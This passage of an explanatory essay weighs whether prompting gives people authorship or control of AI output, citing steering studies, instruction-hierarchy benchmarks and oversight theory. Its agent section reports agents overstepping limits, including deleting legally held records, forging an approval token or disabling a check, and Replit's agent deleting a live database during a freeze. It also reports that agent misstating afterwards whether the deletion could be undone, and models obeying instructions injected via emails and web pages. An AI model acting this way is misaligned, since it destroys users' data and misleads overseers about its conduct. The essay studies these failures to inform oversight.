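log₂(2,496) ≈ 11.3 bits.

His choice conveys less information if some images were obviously better than others, because it was then easier to predict. Picking one of the four variations that followed adds at most two bits.

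Estimates of the information in English vary widely. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites 11.82 bits per word from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and 4.55 from a more recent language model. At these rates, a 50-word prompt would carry about 230 to 590 bits, or 20 to 50 times as much as Allen's choice. The figure could be lower still, since Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text becomes more predictable as the context grows to thousands of characters, although a short prompt offers little context.

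These figures are upper limits on what the words can contribute to the picture, since a phrase like "highly detailed" adds several bits to the prompt but may not change the image. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of what Allen contributed to the generated image came from his wording rather than from choosing among the results. His case for authorship therefore depends much more on the prompts he would not disclose than on how many times he tried.

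The calculation would change if each choice influenced the next round. Choosing one of four images conveys up to two bits, so 624 such rounds could convey up to 1,248 bits without the user typing anything. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Midjourney did not build on earlier rounds in this way in 2022, but models that revise an existing picture can.

### What a count of bits leaves out

Bits measure how much a choice narrows the possibilities, not how much it matters. Whether the lighthouse keeper reads the letter or burns it is one bit if the two are equally likely, but it can change the rest of the story. A seed picked at random from about four billion numbers carries 32 bits, nearly three times as many as Allen's choice of image. But those bits contain none of the person's own conception, because nobody can foresee how a seed will affect the output.

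Contributions can also depend on one another. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematical research, describes a person who reformulates a problem so that an AI system can prove an intermediate result. The person then uses that result to finish the proof. Neither contribution would have been enough alone, and any percentage split between them would depend on whether it was based on time, length or something else.

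Copyright law also sets no minimum number of bits. A one-megabyte picture file contains eight million bits, so even a 590-bit prompt is less than a hundredth of one percent of its size. Sarony's decisions about Wilde's pose and costume would also be a tiny fraction of a digital copy of his photograph, and he was still its author. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, however much information it takes to describe them. A ten-page account of a new way to mend fishing nets contains thousands of bits, but anyone who reads it may use the method.

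## Whether people can steer a model to what they have in mind

Jason Allen says he revised his prompts until Midjourney gave him the picture he had imagined, while the U.S. Copyright Office says he was only re-rolling dice. Researchers can test these accounts by asking people to reproduce a known target picture. If revising a prompt steers the model, the best picture from ten revised prompts should come closer to the target, on average, than the best of ten pictures from one unchanged prompt, whereas re-rolling alone should give no such advantage.

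Both sides of the comparison need the same number of pictures, because someone who generates more pictures and keeps the best one will tend to get closer to the target even without changing the prompt. If closeness to the target follows a bell curve, the best of five pictures from one prompt will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations closer than the mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 closer.

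Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the last picture with the first and tracking average closeness across attempts, rather than looking at the best picture. If people only re-roll the same prompt, the last picture has an even chance of being closer than the first to what they have in mind, and average closeness stays level from one attempt to the next. Steering would raise both that chance and the average closeness of later attempts.

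### Copying a picture the model has made

A person may miss a target because the model cannot produce it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by having each model make a picture from a random caption, then giving a person five attempts to reproduce the picture with the same model. The study covered 277 people, 554 target pictures and ten image models, including DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Other people judged the results.

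The judges said they would be unsatisfied with 60% of the copies and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from re-rolling alone. This figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. The judges also compared each person's first prompt with the goal and with the picture the model produced from it. In 54% of cases, they thought the prompt was a better description of the goal than of the picture. If the model had followed the prompts closely, they would usually have described the picture better.

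Vafa and colleagues also scored closeness with DreamSim, a program designed to match human judgements of similarity, on which identical images score 1. For the eight models other than the two DALL·Es, the average rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. That is good evidence of steering, since re-rolling would have left the average unchanged. But the gain closed only about 16% of the gap to a perfect copy, and most of the gain came by the third attempt. Letting people choose the seed made no significant difference.

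To see how much of the improvement depended on knowing the goal, the researchers gave GPT-4o the first prompts from 100 of these attempts and asked it to write four variations of each with more detail. They didn't show it the goal or any of the pictures. The best picture made from these variations improved on the first by 52% as much as the person's best picture did. With twenty variations, the figure rose to 87%.

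About half of the improvement in people's best pictures could therefore have come from luck and extra detail. The other half apparently depended on seeing the goal and the earlier results, and even five times as many blind variations did not fully make up the difference. Running the first prompt again unchanged would have been a stricter test, because blind rewriting can improve a picture by adding detail.

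A smaller test with five language models found no sign that people could steer them. People had five attempts to make a model rewrite a news headline as a particular goal headline, without using any words that appeared only in the goal. The last version was closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, with a standard error of three points. The ban stopped people from dictating the answer, but it also kept them from correcting a headline in the most natural way, by supplying the right word.

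### Choosing among pictures instead of rewording

Because some goals are easier to recognise than to describe, Vafa and colleagues tested a method in which people typed only the first prompt. In each of four further rounds, the system offered two variations of the current picture, and the person chose one or kept the current one. In one version, the system had learned from simulated users how large to make the changes. The researchers recruited 500 people and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The goals were both ordinary pictures and geometric tile patterns.

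| Method | Ordinary pictures: average gain | Last closer than first | Tile patterns: average gain | Last closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, with learned sizes of change | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Choosing with learned sizes of change produced more than twice the gain that rewording did. Some of this advantage comes from the rules, because people who chose saw two new pictures per round and could reject both, while people who reworded had to accept whatever their last prompt produced. But the ability to keep a good result and build on it is also a real advantage of the method.

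People who selected images got closer to a definite goal than people who wrote prompts, which is awkward for a legal theory that gives little weight to selection. But the experimenters could tell that each choice served the goal because they had fixed it in advance. Someone browsing with no picture in mind might make the same clicks. Allen had a similar tool in Midjourney's variations feature, but by his account he used it for only one round.

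### Scoring the prompt instead of the picture

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, distinguished steering from luck more clearly. In December 2023, they asked people to recreate one of 15 target pictures, such as a woman in a surgical mask holding a red basket of groceries. The 1,893 people in the final analysis each wrote at least ten prompts, and the most successful fifth earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual automatic prompt rewriting, or DALL·E 3 without it.

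The researchers then ran each prompt ten times and averaged how close the pictures came to the target, so one lucky picture had little effect on a prompt's score. Revision steered both models toward the target, but slowly. According to an April 2025 version of the study, scores rose by about 0.0011 per attempt with DALL·E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL·E 3, or about 0.010 and 0.019 over nine revisions. The gain with DALL·E 3 is slightly more than the average difference between the two models, 0.0164, which was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

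Scores dipped on the second attempt because many people wrote as though the model had retained their first prompt. It had not, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office, the 2022 version of Midjourney did not retain earlier prompts either. People still improved, because they remembered what had happened and wrote better prompts. So even when a model has no memory, its users can do more than rerun the same prompt and hope for a better result.

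How much a better prompt helps depends on the model. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL·E 2 group's prompts on DALL·E 3, the change of model accounted for about half of the difference between the groups. The other half came from the DALL·E 3 group's own prompts, which were 24% longer on average. Those prompts did not significantly improve results on DALL·E 2, which apparently could not use the extra description.

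Automatic rewriting cut the benefit of the better model by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, and people could not see the changes. The true reduction may have been larger, because OpenAI's system also altered 59% of the prompts in the group meant to have no rewriting, though less heavily.

Kamath and colleagues found that rewriting helped, but they scored pictures against the words of the prompt, while Jahani and colleagues scored them against a target image. If someone asks for two backpacks and imagines them on tiles, a rewriter that adds a wooden floor follows the prompt but moves the picture away from what the person wanted. The experiment by Jahani and colleagues therefore supports the Office's claim that rewriting reduces control, at least for DALL·E 3 in 2023 and users with a specific picture in mind.

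Neither study directly compared the best result from several revised prompts with the best result from several runs of one prompt, though Vafa and colleagues came close with their blind rewrites. Jahani and colleagues did not measure how well people would have done by luck alone, but they showed that the prompts themselves improved, which matters more for authorship.

### Overshooting and side effects in text

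A rewritten text can miss its goal by changing too much or too little in the way the user asked for. It can also change something the user wanted left alone. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these errors separately. They scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treated the scores as coordinates. A request then has a direction and a distance, and

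miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ distance requested,

side effects = movement at right angles to the request ÷ total movement.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.3, which is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 25%. Formality also rose by 0.3, out of a total distance moved of 0.42, so the side-effects score is 71%.

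That invented case is close to what happened in practice. Across 2,048 combinations of text and goal, the median side-effects score was 72% for Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost as many side effects. Asking for harder text also tended to make it more formal, and Llama 3.3 did worse when a request went against this pattern, such as a request for harder but less formal text.

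Generating several outputs and picking the best reduced these errors more than careful wording did. More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration in a small Llama model, but its side effects remained severe. Picking the best of four outputs from the same model lowered the median error to 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single output from GPT-4.1. Beyond four outputs, each doubling lowered the error by at most 0.031.

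This supports the dice comparison less than it seems to. The researchers picked the best output using exact scores that an ordinary user would not have. The experiment compared re-rolling with different phrasings of a request, but the phrasings came from templates, so it did not test what happens when someone reads a draft and revises the prompt to fix its faults.

Extra training helped more than either. In a simpler version with only difficulty and formality, it reduced the small model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, while the best of 128 outputs from the model without this training reached 0.210. The requests were no more detailed, so much of the original error must have come from the model rather than from any limit on what words can express. This suggests that this part of the control problem can shrink as models improve.

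### Instructions given one message at a time

People often start with a rough request and add details after seeing a draft. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects the result. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, and split each one into pieces. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and in later messages says how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

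Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself, since models given all the pieces together in one list kept 95% of their original performance. The models also kept most of their ability, with their best results falling by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

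Laban and Hayashi trace the problem to models that answer too early. The model guesses the missing details, writes a full solution, and then relies on its guesses even after the user supplies the facts. Repeating every instruction in a final message, with the earlier wrong answers still in the conversation, raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59 to 77. It averaged 93 when it had every instruction from the start.

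The same weakness is somewhat smaller in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team reran the tests on these models and found a 33% drop in accuracy. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the problem persists when models can look up documents.

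*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the follow-ups. This is weaker evidence because the follow-up questions may have been harder.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models fail here because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack ability. Their method for reducing this misreading significantly reduced the performance losses. Their explanation also fits the finding that the best runs stayed fairly good.

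People trying to steer a model can improve their odds of getting the intended result by collecting everything they have learned so far into one prompt and starting a new conversation. As with re-rolling, the model has no memory of earlier attempts, but the new prompt contains the corrections.

### Editing compared with re-rolling

Models that edit pictures on instruction let people correct one thing at a time, which could help a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt has seven requirements and the model has a 50% chance of meeting each one. A picture then has a 1 in 128 chance of meeting all seven, and sixteen separate pictures have a 12% chance of including one that does. Now suppose that each edit has a 50% chance of fixing each remaining error and leaves the correct parts alone. After the first picture and four edits, the chance that everything is right is (31/32)⁷,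 or 80%.

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods, giving each the same number of generations. One method made separate pictures from the same prompt and kept the best. In the other, a vision model compared each picture with the prompt and proposed a correction, which an editing model then carried out. The results below are for prompts that combined seven visual concepts.

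| Model | Generations or edits | All correct, best separate picture | All correct, successive corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 16 | 49.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 12 | 55.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT Image 1 | 12 | 51.3% | 58.9% |

With only one concept, the difference was at most about three points, since separate attempts nearly always produced a correct picture. People who compared the results preferred the corrected pictures 58.7% of the time. These results and the larger gain that Mun and colleagues found for FLUX.2-Klein-9B are strong evidence that targeted revision works better than repeated separate attempts for meeting a list of stated requirements. In both studies, however, software did the steering, and it tried only to match the prompt. A person with a picture in mind can also correct things the prompt never mentioned.

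When a model edits an existing photograph, the result also has to stay faithful to the original. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two editing methods, each allowed four generations. The first repeatedly edited its own latest result. The second made two edits of the original and, if neither was good enough, revised the instruction and made two more edits of the original. Professional retouchers preferred the second method in 102 of 144 cases and the first in 28, with 14 ties.

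Small errors can build up when a model repeatedly edits its own output. The result shows that returning to the unedited original can be better than editing an already edited version, which resembles the advice to start a new conversation with a complete prompt. It does not show that retrying the same instruction is better than rewording it, since the winning method also revised its instruction when the first edits failed.

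Xu and colleagues also list scores for models given three editing instructions in a row. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 scored 75 for following instructions after the first, 56 after the second and 40 after the third, roughly as if each instruction had a 75% chance of success and all of them had to succeed. GPT Image 1.5's score for preserving the rest of the picture fell much less, from 94 to 88. Google's Nano Banana 2 had similar results. Leading editors can therefore change one thing and keep most of the rest, which the U.S. Copyright Office allowed for when it left newer models out of its case against Allen. But these editors still miss many of the requested changes.

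### Masks, numbers and drawings

Some corrections are better made with specialised methods than with written instructions. Xu and colleagues collected 600 editing tasks and had five retouchers mark which results were usable. A general editor working from written instructions produced nothing usable in 256 of them. Specialised methods succeeded on 175 of those 256 by, for example, confining the edit to a masked region, moving an object with a dedicated model or adjusting brightness directly. They helped most with geometry and with enhancing image quality.

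More attempts with the general editor did not close the gap. When a vision model chose from several of its attempts, the choice was usable in 45% of tasks, compared with 68% when the model could also choose results from the specialised methods. In this experiment, software selected the regions and the methods. A person who draws the mask also decides where the change goes. This is one reason Kent Keirsey had a better claim from his region-by-region work on *A Single Piece of American Cheese* than Allen had from his prompts.

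Exact quantities raise the same problem. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) describes a way to give an image model an angle as a number. The researchers asked 33 people which of five pictures best showed a given time on a clock or a given fraction. People chose the picture made this way 91% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The other four pictures came from older models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, so the margin over a leading 2026 model would probably be smaller.

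A drawing can supply many positions and outlines at once. When Kris Kashtanova uploaded a drawing for *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova did not have to describe the arrangement of the stems or the outline of the mask in words. The evidence on masks and angles suggests that this kind of control helps most with shape and placement, where descriptions are weakest. Both are among the expressive elements that copyright protects.

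### How well the dice comparison fits

For the tools of 2022, the comparison fairly describes how little each revision achieved, but it isn't literally true. Nine revisions with DALL·E 2, released that year, improved the average prompt by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the last of five pictures beat the first only 55% of the time, although the average gain was larger than chance would easily explain. Neither study tested the version of Midjourney that Allen used, and he made 624 attempts, far more than the five or ten in the studies. He might have kept making small gains, or stopped improving early and waited for a lucky picture.

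The comparison fits the tools of 2026 much less well. If a user can say what is wrong with a picture, correcting it usually works better than generating more pictures from the same prompt. Corrections can also settle details that the first prompt left open. Someone who dislikes a cat's breed can ask for another, and if the model changes only the cat, the user has now chosen the breed. Re-rolling still describes well what happens to details that the user never notices or cannot put into words.

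These conclusions about 2026 rest mostly on tests in which software gave the corrections. The most useful missing experiment would follow people through many edits with a current editing model and compare revised instructions with unchanged ones. If each edit succeeded 75% of the time and users could retry failed edits, twenty changes would take about 27 edits on average. GPT Image 1.5's score for preserving the rest of the picture fell by about three points with each further edit, so a user might get all twenty changes but lose other parts of the picture they wanted to keep.

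## Whether written instructions keep AI agents within limits

A language model working as an agent has access to tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account, so it can take actions as well as write text. The model writes a command, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text so far, and the model uses that text to write the next command. This cycle can repeat for hours after a single request. For example, an agent asked to bring a database back under its size limit decides which files to open, which records to delete and when to stop, usually without any further prompt. A user can discard an unwanted picture, but may not notice that an agent has deleted a record until it is too late to recover it.

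### Whose instructions come first

An agent can receive instructions from several parties, and these may conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks them in what it calls the chain of command. In the latest version, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Developers, often called operators elsewhere, are the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. They write the system prompt, so a bank can limit its agent to questions about accounts, and a customer should not be able to lift that limit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the order of authority barely changed in the October 2026 revision.

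Standing instructions come from more places than this ranking suggests. Coding agents also read them from files with names such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Two such files can contradict each other, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) set out to test that situation. The software that runs an agent may also add instructions. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes one open-source program that adds "Keep working until the task is actually complete" to the system prompt, whatever the user has asked for. The more rules a system prompt contains, the more likely an answer is to break one.

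OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, and asks models to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec itself warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. Under the Spec, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and ask when the meaning is unclear. They should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action.

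Reading instructions as evidence of intent helps when they are incomplete. A person who asks an agent to clear out old files probably does not want it to delete the tax records. But the model must then also decide how far a restriction reaches, so how well the restriction holds depends on the model's interpretation. OpenAI's Model Spec also describes how its models are meant to behave, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

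### Tests with conflicting instructions

In early 2025, models usually failed to put the system prompt ahead of a conflicting user request. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models pairs of instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user request for fewer than five. Given only one such instruction, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, each model followed the system prompt, on average, between 10% and 46% of the time. The models rarely mentioned the conflict, so an operator would have had little warning. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4o followed it on simple requests from 47% to 64%.

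Newer models do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations and found that the system prompt prevailed over the user 84.6% of the time on average, and 98.3% of the time with GPT-5.4. The two studies used different conflicts, so these figures do not measure the improvement exactly. The average depended heavily on what the system prompt required:

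| Requirement in the system prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Stay within permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Use a tool only with permitted settings or targets | 91.5% |
| Do not use one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Use no tools except those named | 70.4% |
| Use no tools at all | 53.2% |

The models followed even a rule as simple as a ban on all tools only about half the time when the user's request encouraged tool use. Not every model had this weakness, since GPT-5.4 scored perfectly on the three rules about which tools to use.

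Wording also helped when users directly asked for something the system prompt prohibited. Average compliance with the prohibition was 78.3% with a plain rule and 93.2% with one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

McCauley and colleagues also put conflicting instructions into material that the models read while working, such as emails and web pages. Such material has no authority, but the models resisted its instructions only 69.6% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each scenario contained only one user request, so these tests show little about what happens late in a long task.

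### Added instructions that help, and some that do harm

Lee and colleagues tested how added instructions affected agents given tasks they could not finish without breaking a documented rule. In one task, the agent had to shrink a record store to a target size, but it could do so only by deleting records under a legal hold, which the company was obliged to keep. The safe course was to stop and report the problem.

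Four models broke the rule in 29.2% of runs. The researchers then added an instruction to finish the task and sent a reminder, up to six times, whenever the agent tried to stop early. The violation rate doubled to 58.3%. Operators have a good reason to write such instructions. OpenAI's prompting guide recommended telling a model to "keep going," one of several reminders that OpenAI credited with an improvement of close to 20% on a coding test. The advice is useful when the task is possible but harmful when it is not, and the person writing the prompt often cannot know in advance whether it is.

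Another instruction told the agent to keep notes on its actions and what each decision relied on. Across the three models tested, the violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, but the effect varied widely between models. A commercial model's rate fell to 2.1%, while that of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, stayed at 54.2% even though it wrote the notes in all 48 runs.

Messages sent during the run also affected how often agents broke the rule. With three open models, the violation rate was 65.3% when a simulated user expressed trust and told the agent to "just handle it," and 41.7% when the user asked whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why. Neither message mentioned the rule. All these rates come from tasks designed to be impossible, so they do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

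The same tasks show that ranking instructions by their source can lead to the wrong action. The rule about legal holds was in a document, which ranks below the user's request, so an agent that applied the order mechanically would delete the records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a model told to post its results only to Slack followed a project's documentation instead and posted them publicly on GitHub. The model should follow the document in the first case and the user's instruction in the second. It can get both right only by judging what its user would want, so the Spec's emphasis on intent is hard to avoid, however much freedom that gives the model.

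### A rule that has to hold for a thousand steps

Suppose that an agent follows a rule at each step with probability 0.999, and that the steps are independent. The probability that it never breaks the rule in 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An agent that almost always follows an instruction in single-step tests would therefore follow it all the way through only about 37% of such tasks. The table shows other cases.

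| Rule followed at each step | Holds for 10 steps | Holds for 100 steps | Holds for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For the rule to hold throughout 99% of thousand-step tasks, the agent could break it in no more than about one step in 100,000. Better training lowers the failure rate. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Arrives* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If the failure rate per step in the example fell by half, the rule would hold throughout 61% of tasks instead of 37%.

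Real steps are not independent, and the calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk if the agent has reason to break the rule at only a few steps. For example, a ban on deleting records matters only when deleting one would help the agent. If that happens at 20 of the 1,000 steps, the rule holds 98% of the time.

Failures can also cluster in a few runs. An agent might misunderstand the rule at the start of one run in ten and then break it at 1% of its steps, but never break it in the other nine runs. The average failure rate is still one step in a thousand, but the agent now follows the rule throughout 90% of runs. The bad runs are worse, with about ten violations each.

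The calculation is too optimistic if the agent becomes less reliable during a long run. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models kept following two instructions over long conversations: a ban on bullet points and a requirement to include an incident number. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it always included the number, so anyone checking only for the number would have missed the decline. Two other models also became less likely to obey the ban, while Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke it. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

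One mistake can also make others more likely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that miss an exception or a prohibition in their instructions and then run a series of commands that ignore it, until they have wrongly changed much of a computer system. Counting those commands as independent errors would be misleading because they all follow from the same oversight.

### The code freeze at Replit

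In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin described the project day by day on social media. In a July 18 post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he wrote that he had been eager to get back to work with Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes." So the instruction had already failed, apparently more than once, before the agent deleted his database. Tom's Hardware reports that he had also complained of overwritten code and invented data. After the deletion, in a post quoted by The Stack, he asked how anyone could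 use the product for real work "if it ignores all orders."

His posts show that the freeze did not stop the agent, but not why. The model may have lost track of the instruction, misread it, or treated deletion as something the freeze did not cover. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it answered that it had acted without authorisation. That answer adds little, because a model generates an account of its own conduct the same way it generates any other text, and the account can be wrong. Lemkin seems to have believed another of its answers, that nobody could undo the deletion, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described how to restore an earlier version of a project, including its database.

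### Instructions and permissions

The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still delete the database. The database itself enforces permissions, so if the agent's account can read the data but not change it, the database rejects a delete command even if the model has forgotten or misunderstood its instructions. Geeks Around Globe reports that Replit began separating databases after the incident, which would keep an agent working on a test copy away from the live one.

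Some instructions are easy to replace in this way. The clearest example is the ban on all tools, which models followed only 53.2% of the time in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. An operator who never wants an agent to use tools can ensure this by not connecting any.

A technical limit works only if it is built properly and the agent cannot change it. In another task devised by Lee and colleagues, software could go live only with an approval token from a release manager, who had not issued one. But the agent could create the token itself or switch off the check, so this seemingly technical limit worked only if the model complied with it, like any written rule. A requirement for the user's approval can weaken in a similar way. Lee and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in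 more than 40%.

Permissions also cannot replace every instruction. No setting can make an agent write down the basis for each decision, as the instruction to keep notes did. In the third task from Lee and colleagues, the agent had to send a partner a list of customers, but the privacy policy did not clear some of them for sharing. Blocking all outgoing files would have protected those customers but also stopped the agent from sharing the others. A filter could have removed only the protected names if it had a software-readable record of which customers were cleared. Without such a record, the operator has to put the rule in words and rely on the model to apply it.

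## What human oversight requires beyond writing the prompt

When an organisation has to rely on a model to apply a written rule, it can still have a person check what the model did. Whether this check gives the person control doesn't depend on whether they are the author of the output. An overseer has to notice when something is going wrong and be able to stop it, but doesn't have to determine the expression in the work, as an author does. A newspaper editor who cuts a false accusation from an article controls what the paper prints without having written the article, and could do the same if a model had written it from a six-word prompt.

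A decision to publish or reject a text carries at most one bit of information, a tiny amount compared with the choices that go into a thousand words, but a reviewer can use it to keep the whole text from readers. So even if the U.S. Copyright Office is right that prompts give people little control over expression, a person with no more control than that could still oversee a model well.

Writing the prompt does not prove oversight. Someone who spends a week on a prompt and publishes whatever comes back has shaped the text without checking it. Clicking "accept" might make a person an author under the theory of authorship by adoption, but it is evidence of oversight only if the person would have noticed a bad result and rejected it.

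### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) write mainly about weapons but also apply their account to self-driving cars. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in a process without really controlling it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

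Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Its answers were right, but it based them on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

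Suppose a hospital clerk asks a model to summarise a patient's record for the next doctor and to mention any allergies, and the summary mentions penicillin. The model is responding to the allergies in the record only if it would have named a different allergy for a patient who had a different one, and none for a patient who had none. The clerk cannot tell whether it would have done so from reading one summary.

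The condition applies to people and machines together, so a pharmacist who compares each summary with the record can supply some of the responsiveness that the model lacks. The finding that people often fail to steer a model to a result they have in mind therefore does not rule out control, because they may still recognise and reject a wrong result.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Randomness does not remove this responsibility, because someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random method. A person can therefore be responsible for a result without having determined it, whereas the Copyright Office requires an author to have determined enough of the expression.

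The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, so nobody meets the condition. A hospital can have the same problem if the model's developers know that it drops details from long records, while the clerk knows only that she will have to answer for the summary.

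### Four conditions for the person who oversees

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A clerk who only writes the prompt and accepts the result may meet some of these conditions, but those two acts do not show that she does.

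Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The clerk has it if she can hold back a bad summary. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's objections. If the software copies the summary into the patient's file before she clicks "accept", that button is a pseudo-option. So is approving an AI agent's final report when the agent has already deleted the records.

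Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risks and how to reduce them. Someone who only writes a prompt and accepts the result falls furthest short of this requirement. The clerk knows what she asked for and can read what the model wrote, but she can't tell from either what is in the patient's record. To find a missing allergy, she has to open the record, and she may also need to know which omissions are dangerous.

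Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive and to act on a decision. Sterz and colleagues point out that watching a fleet of automated vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A clerk who has to approve 400 summaries in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each, and few people could read a medical record carefully at that pace.

Finally, she has to want to reduce the risk, and she may not if her manager judges her by the number of summaries she clears. Making her account for her decisions might encourage her to pay attention, but if she has to write a report only when she rejects a summary, she may approve summaries that she doubts.

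Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. So an organisation that gives an overseer no real power or knowledge cannot fairly blame that person. People in such a position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

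### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

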